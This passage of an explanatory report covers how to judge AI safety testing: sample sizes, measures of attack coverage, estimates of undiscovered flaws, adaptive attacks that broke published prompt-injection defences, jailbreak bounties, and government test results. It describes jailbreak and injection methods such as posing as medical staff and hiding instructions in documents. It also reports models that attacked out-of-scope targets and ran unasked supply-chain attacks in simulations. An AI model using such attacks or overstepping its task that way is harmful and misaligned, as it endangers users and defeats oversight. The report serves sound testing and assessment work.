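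| What the clean run achieves | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe system would produce it less than 5 percent of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

These figures follow from Kaur's formulas. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so a clean run on it could support all three claims in the first column but only the weakest in the second. A system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would produce a clean run on 520 prompts 59 percent of the time.

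The assessor can choose a row by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose she considers approving an unsafe chatbot 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and before testing she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. She should then require evidence that cuts the odds of it being unsafe a hundredfold, which is the last row. If she already suspects that the chatbot is unsafe, she needs even more evidence.

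The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges. The weakness is in the inputs, because Kaur assumes the harm rates and the result depends on which rate counts as acceptable. If an acceptable system fails a tenth as often as an unsafe one, instead of half as often, the 915 prompts in the table fall to 509. The analysis also comes from a single preprint by a security company's research arm, so independent statisticians should examine its assumptions before a regulator adopts its thresholds.

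### Campaigns, controls and clusters

The ladder counts independent prompts, so an expert's whole campaign, in which each attack builds on the last answer, is only one trial. Suppose a tester decides early on that the chatbot is most vulnerable to users posing as medical staff, and spends a hundred prompts posing as nurses, doctors and pharmacists. If the weak point is actually how it handles uploaded letters, all hundred prompts miss it for the same reason. A second trial would need a different tester, or at least a fresh start that uses nothing from the first.

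One campaign can still be worth thousands of prompts. What matters is how much more often the team breaks unsafe systems than acceptable ones. If it breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a clean campaign is nine times as likely from an acceptable system:

(1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

At an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But if the team also breaks 85 percent of acceptable systems, a clean campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A team that breaks nearly everything has a high attack success rate, but its rare failures are weak evidence that a system is safe. Kaur's percentages are illustrative and don't describe any real team.

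To estimate the first percentage, the assessor needs a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. The developer could plant a flaw in a copy of the hospital's chatbot, give the copy to several teams without telling them where the flaw is, and count how many find it. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the planted flaws.

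A few control runs are not enough to estimate the detection rate precisely. If nine teams out of ten find the planted flaw, the true detection rate could still be as low as 61 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a clean campaign would shift the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from the control. Estimating how often a team breaks acceptable systems is even harder, because someone has to establish independently that those systems are acceptable.

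Fixed prompts have a milder version of the same problem, because test writers often produce many variations on a few templates. If one version of a fake-nurse prompt fails, the others probably will too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 25 prompts per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The effective sample size of 520 prompts is 520 ÷ 3.4, or about 153.

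Putting 153 into the earlier formula raises the bound from 0.57 percent to about 1.9 percent. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters. With the same inputs, that model gives about 1.2 percent, still twice the original bound. If ρ were 1, every prompt in a cluster would give the same result, and the 520 prompts would provide only as much information as about 21 independent ones.

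Kaur gives a real case in which the unit of counting was unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between about 0.3 and 3.1 percent. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not report how many answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is what matters to a user who receives a single answer.

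### Refuting a claim and bounding a risk

Some engineers think testing can only refute a safety claim. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who oppose assigning any probabilities to design faults, because they think doing so wastes effort and tempts people to delude themselves. These critics are right that no number of safely handled prompts can prove a chatbot impossible to trick. Their worry about self-delusion is also reasonable, since a figure such as 0.57 percent looks equally precise whether the testers sampled real messages or copied an old list of attacks.

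The reactor tests show that the critics overstate their case. Thousands of clean tests are good evidence of a low failure rate if the demands are realistic, the trials are independent and failures can be detected dependably. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that such measurement is possible in some cases but unlikely to be practical in all. Littlewood and Strigini add that people who reject probabilities still need to show that their preferred methods make accidents rarer, and that this is itself a question about probability.

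Littlewood and Wright warn against treating 99 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 as though the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000. There is still a 1 percent chance that the rate is higher, and the bound does not show whether it would be slightly higher or whether the system would fail almost every time.

If testers drew the 520 prompts at random from real patients' messages, the hospital's assessor could accept, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 0.57 percent of similar messages would get dangerous advice. She might still refuse approval, because at 10,000 messages a week that bound allows up to 57 dangerous answers. If the testers wrote the prompts as attacks, the bound would apply only to attacks produced in the same way. To judge how well the chatbot would resist other kinds of attack, she needs to know how much of the range of possible attacks the testers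 covered.

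## Measuring how much of the attack space a red team covered

The hospital's assessor can count the attacks that testers tried on the chatbot, but she can't calculate what fraction of all possible attacks this covers, because no one can list them all. She has to use something countable instead, such as the combinations in a threat model, the techniques in a published catalogue, the testers' hours or the neurons inside the model. Serious flaws can remain even when the score on any of these is high.

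### Combinations in a threat model

Suppose the hospital's threat model lists three attackers: a patient, someone posing as staff, and an outsider who plants text in documents. It also lists three harms: dangerous dosing advice, a leak of another patient's records, and a false pharmacy order. With two languages, that makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. If the testers tested 15 of them, coverage is 83 percent.

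A high score lets the assessor say that the testers checked most of the listed dangers. The list of gaps is more useful to her than the percentage. If the three missing combinations are the outsider's three attacks in Spanish, she can't approve the chatbot for reading Spanish documents, however well it did elsewhere.

The developer usually writes the threat model, so it can raise its score by leaving out an attacker, such as a disgruntled employee. A combination also counts as covered whether the red team made one half-hearted attempt or worked on it for a week. The assessor can reduce both problems by having someone else review the threat model and by setting a minimum effort for each combination. *Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends a more exact threat model, which defines a successful attack, assigns a weight to each harmful goal, and describes the attacker's resources and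 information. Weighting could show that three missing combinations out of 18 account for half the risk.

### Techniques in a catalogue

A public catalogue of attack techniques gives the assessor a list that the developer did not write. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compiled one for prompt injection and use it in *AUTOPI*. It sorts attacks into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, based on how the planted text is worded and structured. They define technique coverage as the share of these with which an attacker succeeds at least once against a given target.

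Their program, AUTOPI, can either write an attack for every sub-technique and rework the ones that fail, or keep reworking a single known attack. They compared it with other automated attackers on AgentDojo, a set of test scenarios for AI agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel. The target was an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which it succeeded | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
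|---|---|---|
| CtH, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 |
| AUTOPI, reworking one known attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner, using a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 |
| AUTOPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 |

The success rates come from runs that used roughly equal amounts of computing, while the technique counts come from longer runs of the rival programs. CtH succeeded about twice as often as the broadest search, but more than 99 percent of its successes included a claim of authority. A developer that tested only with CtH would learn a lot about the model's weakness to such claims but little about its other weaknesses.

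For a clean result, the assessor needs a different count, because a chatbot that resisted every attack and one that nobody attacked would both score zero on this measure. She should ask what share of the techniques the testers tried, and how well they tried them. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, AUTOPI's broadest search succeeded in only 6 of 97 scenarios, with nine techniques. The model may resist the other 25 techniques, or the program may have been bad at writing attacks that use them.

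The coverage score also depends on how finely attacks are categorized. The broadest search against Qwen found working attacks in all six classes, 91 percent of the techniques and 59 percent of the sub-techniques, so a developer could truthfully report any of the three figures. Each attack in that search was built around a single sub-technique, whereas the median hand-written attack template combines three techniques. The 34 techniques can form 5,984 combinations of three, and no one is likely to test them all.

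A red team can also try a technique without finding all the successful attacks it allows. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, but only 36 percent when the attacker concentrated on one technique. The general attacker had evidently missed some successful attacks that used that technique.

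AUTOPI's advantage may be smaller than the table suggests, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, AUTOPI averages 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4. The researchers designed both AUTOPI and the catalogue used to score it, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

### When two success rates are comparable

The attackers in the table faced the same target and scenarios, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Published attack success rates often come from different targets, scenarios and ways of judging success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that two rates are comparable only if they are accurate estimates of comparable quantities.

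One of its examples is a study that reported success rates of 89 percent for one attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for another. The first attack had 392 answers to each harmful request and needed only one of them to be harmful. The second had one answer. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful answer about 98 percent of the time:

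1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The paper likens this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Its researchers then sent requests with no special attack to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, and got at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of them. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in another study had scored 88 percent on this model, although that study used a different judge.

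The requests can be flawed too. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. The researchers thought that only one of its ten requests about political activities would clearly make a model violate OpenAI's policy if it complied. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. If the hospital's testers counted ordinary questions about doses as attacks, the chatbot could appear dangerous just for answering them.

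Finally, somebody or some program has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and judges make two kinds of error:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two chatbots both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of each chatbot's answers. If the judge catches 90 percent of the first chatbot's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 60 percent. If it catches 76 percent of the second chatbot's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46 percent. The second chatbot looks safer only because the judge misses more of its harmful answers and wrongly flags fewer of its harmless ones.

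The same thing could happen when the hospital's developer patches its chatbot, since the new version may phrase its answers differently. The assessor should ask for the judge's error rates on both versions before she accepts that the patch worked. Attempt 214 is still a failure whatever the overall rate, because it produced a confirmed dangerous answer.

### Hours, attempts and skill

Effort is the easiest measure to put in a contract, but equal numbers of attempts can involve very different amounts of work. In Damianakis and Psounis' tests, each PIMiner attempt took more than 20 times as much computing as an AUTOPI attempt, so PIMiner's 32 attempts per scenario used about as much computing as AUTOPI's 529. Preparation also matters. CtH, which its makers had trained on other targets, succeeded on its first attempt in 42.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 10.4 percent for the standard attack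 that AUTOPI started from.

Human testers surely vary at least as much. Anyone who reports "500 hours" of testing therefore needs to state who the testers were, what they already knew about the system, what access they had and what tools they used. With those details, the assessor can say that attackers of a certain kind failed after a certain amount of effort, but she can't calculate from the hours what share of the possible attacks they covered.

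More effort also brings diminishing returns. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Falk studied fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to try to make it crash. With twice as many machines, fuzzing found the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time could require doubling the number of machines. If red teaming behaves similarly, extending the hospital's test from 12 staff weeks to 24 might add only a few findings.

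Automated attackers' results also vary between runs. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a success rate describes a single session and may not be reproducible. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured this variation by giving four AI models 100 attempts each at attacking an identical server with three deliberately insecure services. The target was conventional software rather than a chatbot, but its flaws were known, so it served as a positive control.

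| AI attacker | Runs that exploited all three services | Notable reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 of 100 | Rarely fell short |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 100 | An overloaded provider cut 39 runs short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 of 100 | Ran out of steps in 23 runs |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 of 100 | Declared itself finished too early in 52 runs |

These models are older, and their settings differ too much to rank them wisely, but the results show that one automated run can prove little. An assessor who ran the Qwen attacker once would have had a 75 percent chance of getting an incomplete result. In about half the runs, the program would have reported that it had finished. Erdem also had to correct an earlier draft that had similarly confused missing results with clean ones, by counting the provider's failures as Claude refusing to attack.

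An assessor can use a planted flaw, or positive control, to decide how many runs she needs. If each run finds the flaw 56 percent of the time, four independent runs will find it at least once more than 95 percent of the time. At 25 percent per run, she needs 11. Repetition won't help with a flaw that the testing program never tests for. GPT-4o-mini tried a password from one service on another in 49 of its 100 runs, and Qwen did so in 57. Claude and Gemini never did in 100 runs each, perhaps because the test software showed them less of their earlier work.

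### Coverage inside the network

Researchers have also tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks. Aviation engineers use code coverage to find untested parts of a program. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. In the paper's tests, ten random inputs ran all of a network's code but activated at most about a third of its neurons. Neuron coverage therefore seemed to distinguish a thorough test from a superficial one.

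Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, turned out to be a poor guide to finding defects. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests for image networks to increase neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, used images that looked less natural and were more biased towards particular outputs. A neuron can respond to many unrelated features, so activating it once reveals little about how it will behave in other combinations.

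Later work on language models has found a narrower use for such measures. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that jailbreak attempts and ordinary requests activate neurons in different patterns, which could help a developer detect attacks. Coverage measures could also help testers notice when a thousand prompts all produce much the same activity inside the model. An assessor can't conclude from a high coverage score that few flaws remain.

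### Estimating what nobody found

Statisticians can estimate what a search has missed from the pattern of what it found. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one such method during their wartime codebreaking. Suppose 200 independent campaigns against the chatbot each yield one finding, and 12 types of flaw appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next campaign will find a new type is:

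12 ÷ 200 = 6 percent

We can estimate the chance that another campaign would find a new flaw by removing each of the 200 campaigns in turn and checking whether the other 199 found its flaw. For 12 campaigns, or 6 percent, they did not. The next campaign therefore probably has about a 6 percent chance of finding a flaw that the first 200 missed.

The other common method comes from ecologists, who catch fish, mark and release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the flaws, the total is:

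20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws, so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain undiscovered. This figure is rough because it depends heavily on the small number of flaws that both teams found. With four shared findings instead of six, the estimated total would be 75, and with eight it would be about 38.

The two-team method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the chatbot has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. Each team has an 80 percent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5 percent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 20 flaws, 16 easy and 4 hard. The teams have about 13 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31. Together the teams have found 27 flaws, so they would conclude that about 4 remain, when the true number is 73.

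When teams use the same tools or read each other's reports, their findings overlap more, which further lowers the estimated number of flaws. Specialisation reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. If one team attacked only in Spanish and the other only through documents, they could share no findings even if the chatbot had few flaws.

Good-Turing works better when some flaws are hard to find, but only as a forecast for another campaign of the same kind. Suppose the chatbot has 50 more flaws, and a campaign has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any given one. Together they add only 0.05 percentage points to a campaign's chance of finding something new, and 200 campaigns would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time. An attacker with a method that none of the testers had might find one in an afternoon, so the 6 percent estimate would be far too low for that attacker.

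Both methods also require agreement on what counts as one flaw. If the assessor counts false claims to be a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist as three flaws, she will have more one-off findings than if she counts them as one.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied these methods from ecology to software testing, with bugs or newly reached parts of a program in place of species. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) then showed that the standard estimates put the remaining risk much too low for many modern fuzzers. These fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and build on them, so their chance of finding a given bug rises over time, but the estimates assume that it stays fixed. An engineer who relied on these estimates might stop the fuzzer orders of magnitude too early.

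Red teams also build on what they learn, so the assessor should apply Good-Turing across separate campaigns with fresh testers, not to the prompts within one campaign. When a fuzzer finds no bugs, the rate at which it reaches new code still helps to bound the risk, because an input can't trigger a bug in code that it doesn't reach. The assessor has no equivalent signal, and neuron coverage is not a good enough substitute.

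### Whether vague red teaming does more harm than good

Coverage is hard to measure, and some researchers doubt that red teaming without stated goals reveals much. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed published exercises and found little agreement about the purpose of red teaming, what testers should attack or what they should report. They accepted that red teaming can be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

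*AI Act*, from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, summarises a proposal with a similar complaint, that developers often lack clear goals and so it is unclear "whether and when a model has been adequately tested". The researchers want independent parties to fill four roles: organising the test, attacking the model, confirming the findings and developing the model. The developer would pay less if the testers found fewer problems, so it would have a reason to test thoroughly beforehand. But testers whose income depends on findings might concentrate on flaws that are quick to find, when the assessor most needs to know about those that are hard to find.

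Defenders of open-ended red teaming can answer that much of it was never meant to measure anything. *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticizes success rates but accepts that red teaming can prove a failure exists and reveal dangers nobody had thought to list. For example, a team confined to predefined goals might never have tried hiding an instruction in a discharge letter.

This argument supports red teaming well when the testers find something, but it supports a clean result much less, because an assessor can conclude almost nothing from a search whose goals, limits and effort are not stated. The assessor should therefore require the developer to define the attackers, the harms and what counts as failure, but let testers choose their methods. Testers should also report dangers outside the defined scope.

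### What the draft international standards cover

Two unfinished technical specifications from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, may eventually make red-team reports more consistent. In summer 2026 both were still at stage 20.00, which means the committee had registered the project, and publication was some way off.

Part 7 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series covers red teaming for all types of AI system. According to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), it will give guidance on identifying risks and attack routes, planning and running tests, and documenting and reporting the findings. The scope does not mention when testers should stop. The committee registered the project in April 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026.

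Part 8 covers generative systems that take in text and produce text, like the hospital's chatbot. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as a way to make test results more reproducible and comparable. According to ISO's project page, a working group has prepared a draft, which will also cover analysis of results and good documentation practice.

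The proposal for Part 8, published in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model's behaviour. It also treats red teaming and benchmarking as complementary. The standard would describe what a test should cover but would not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts.

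Leaving the numbers out makes sense, because a suitable minimum for a recipe assistant would be far too low for a chatbot that discusses opioids. But two laboratories could follow the same standard, one with a hundred prompts and the other with a hundred thousand, and their clean results would not be comparable. The hospital's assessor will therefore have to set her own minimum.

### A rule for when to stop

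No single measure can tell her when to stop, but she can combine several so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. She could let testing end when all of these are true:

1. Testers have attacked every combination in the threat model, or the developer has explained in writing why it can't occur.
2. They have tried every technique in a named and dated catalogue, with enough repeat runs to find comparable planted flaws at least 95 percent of the time.
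3. Two teams have worked separately for at least six staff weeks each, and the assessor has used their overlap to look for signs that much remains unfound.
4. After the last fix, testers have completed 60 separate one-day campaigns without finding a new type of serious flaw.

If 60 campaigns find no new serious flaw, the rule of three puts the chance of finding one in the next campaign below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Those campaigns take another 12 staff weeks with one tester each. The assessor has to set the number of campaigns in advance, because a team that stops the first time it goes a while without finding a new serious flaw may just have been unlucky.

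If a campaign finds a new serious flaw, the developer must fix it and the testers must start another block. Suppose a chatbot has a 5 percent chance of a new finding per campaign, and the fixes don't reduce it. The chatbot has a 4.6 percent chance of getting through one block of 60 campaigns, but about a 21 percent chance of getting through at least one of five blocks. Each new block should therefore be longer than the last, as in Littlewood and Wright's approach to reactor software. The assessor could also set a limit, after which the developer has to remove the function that keeps failing.

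The last condition is expensive to meet properly. The campaigns should be independent, so the hospital needs many testers who have not seen one another's results. Automated attackers would be cheaper, but 60 runs of the same program would miss the same kinds of attacks.

Even then, the assessor has learned only that more testing of this kind is unlikely to find much. If each one-day campaign has a 5 percent chance of finding a new serious flaw, 14 attackers who each run one have about an even chance of finding at least one flaw between them. She still has to decide whether the hospital could detect and stop an attack the testers missed. She should also reopen testing when someone publishes a technique the catalogue lacks, since the second condition then no longer covers all known attacks.

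## How clean results for AI safeguards have held up

When the hospital's assessor accepts a clean result, she assumes that later attackers will do no better than the testers did. Researchers have attacked enough AI safeguards a second time to provide some evidence on whether such assumptions hold. Most of that evidence concerns prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden.

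### Twelve defences attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The defences' developers had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence, and a large amount of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

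| Defence | Earlier result for attackers | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which remind the model what the user asked for | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on sample attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel, which plants a secret test in the prompt | Near zero | Succeeded in every case |

For the defences in the first row, Nasr and colleagues ran both the fixed and the adaptive attacks on the same set of scenarios, so the large difference in results comes from the attacker. The most resistant of the 12 defences was PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, and they got past it 71 percent of the time. Another defence, MELON, relies partly on attackers not knowing how it works. Attackers succeeded against it 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent of the time with it.

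More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break AI safeguards. In the scenarios that both people and an automated attacker tried, people collectively broke every one and the automated attacker broke 69 percent. An assessor who relied on the automated attacker would have recorded clean results in nearly a third of those scenarios, even though people could break them.

These results seriously undermine tests that use fixed lists of attacks, but they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could withstand a well-resourced attacker, and chose not to measure how much work it took to break. They also mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas a commercial product may combine several and have staff watching for attacks. Stacking filters did not stop their attacks, though they still consider filters useful against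 unsophisticated ones.

### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic gave its constitutional classifiers a much harder first test. These filters check what users send to its Claude models and what the models answer. Anthropic trains them from written rules about which content to allow and uses them mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question in a field. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 people took part over two months. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417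 hours). Nobody found a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a demonstration system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. On 9 February, The Decoder reported, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic reported that four participants had passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one.

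It would be easy to conclude that the prototype was stronger than the demonstration system, but the two results could also differ by luck. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average of one every 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is:

e^(−4,720 ÷ 3,700) ≈ 0.28

A system no stronger than the one that was broken would therefore have passed the first exercise more than a quarter of the time. The public challenge also made attacks easier. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated its filters.

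In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who all work at Anthropic, report further tests of the 2025 design and three successors. They count an attack as a high-risk flaw if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and as universal if it gets them for all eight.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty hunters |
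|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers (the 2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter backed up by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The third version is the most instructive for an assessor, because people outside the bounty programme also attacked it. Bounty hunters sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside experts did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. Although the clean result was accurate for the bounty's participants, an assessor who relied on it would have underestimated what better-equipped attackers could do.

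The final version has the lowest rate of high-risk flaws per query, and it refused only 0.05 percent of requests in a trial on live traffic. But it received the fewest attack queries, 198,000 over an estimated 1,736 hours. If it were no better than the 2025 design, testers would find about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average in that many queries, and none about 32 percent of the time. They would find at most one high-risk flaw about 12 percent of the time. The final version is probably stronger than the 2025 design, but these tests can't establish by how much. The calculation also favors the final version, because it treats each discovery as independent even though testers learn from their own attempts.

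### What counted as a failure

Anthropic's clean results also depend on what it counted as a successful attack. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty asked for a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Participants did extract some harmful information. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, nobody got answers to more than six of the ten questions, but that limit still allows for considerable partial success.

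Sharma and colleagues have a reasonable argument for their choice. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them. An attack that gets answers to two questions out of ten may not help him enough to succeed. This argument doesn't apply to the hospital, because a single wrong dose can kill a patient.

One participant in the bounty seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced the result to a fault in how they had deployed the system and did not count it against the classifiers. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but an assessor certifying the whole product would have to record a failure, because the attacker gets the same information whichever part is at fault.

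### Minutes to hours at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading AI companies by trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, says that AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The answers its testers obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

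The work needed to find these jailbreaks varied widely. AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one took more than 7 hours of expert effort, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

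Two systems are too few to show a trend, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some other recent systems. The same model could be much easier to break on subjects outside biology, because developers had built extra filters only for the most dangerous topics. Open-weight models, which users can download and alter, were especially hard to protect because users can switch off the filters.

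More capable models were not reliably harder to break either. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the differences in resistance. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into its defences. The hospital's developer therefore can't cite its use of a newer model, or that model's good record on biological weapons, as proof that its chatbot is safe, and somebody has to test the chatbot's defences against giving bad dosing advice.

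Even the 7-hour figure may soon be out of date. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool may need less expert time, so developers can't assume that attacks will keep requiring more effort.

### When the tested system is not the product

Testers often attack a different version of a system from the one people use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests of the model without the filters that protect it in normal use. A good result also applies to the product if its filters only block answers, but a bad result may not, since the filters might have stopped the attack.

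The prototype in Anthropic's bounty blocked far more requests than a practical product could, so the clean result does not apply to a more permissive version. An assessor needs to know whether each difference between the tested system and the product made the attacker's job easier or harder in the test.

Results also depend on the choice of attacks and the number of attempts. In OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions in documents and web pages, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled against 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27 percent for Sol.

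If each attempt independently had the 0.21 percent chance of success found in OpenAI's tests, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed only about 3 percent of the time. Neither figure is wrong, because the attacks and settings differed, and both indicate that Astra is harder to attack than Sol. But a hospital whose chatbot reads outside documents should plan around the chance that at least one of many attacks succeeds, preferably measured with attacks that the developer didn't choose.

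### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra that point in opposite directions

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack computers outside its assigned task. It gave the model extremely hard hacking challenges and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system that a well-behaved model should leave alone. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns in the system card that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

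On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol. Nobody had asked the models to carry out these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of their task.

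Astra was therefore better behaved than Sol in one test and worse in the other. The results are compatible because each test gave the model a different way to overstep. But an assessor who had seen only OpenAI's result of zero might have assumed that Astra would show the same restraint in other hacking tasks.

AISI measured the 29.2 percent rate in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, switched off. The rate is therefore not an estimate of how many of Astra's users will set off an attack. Most users also never ask a model to hack anything. If the filters stopped 95 percent of such attacks, the rate in the same simulation would fall to about 1.5 percent, but a test with the filters off can't measure how many they would stop. An attack also has to work before it counts as completed, so Astra's higher rate could reflect greater skill as well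 as greater willingness.

The figure shows that, in situations like these, the product's safety depends heavily on its filters and monitoring. An assessor who saw it should ask for tests in which the model tries to get past those safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

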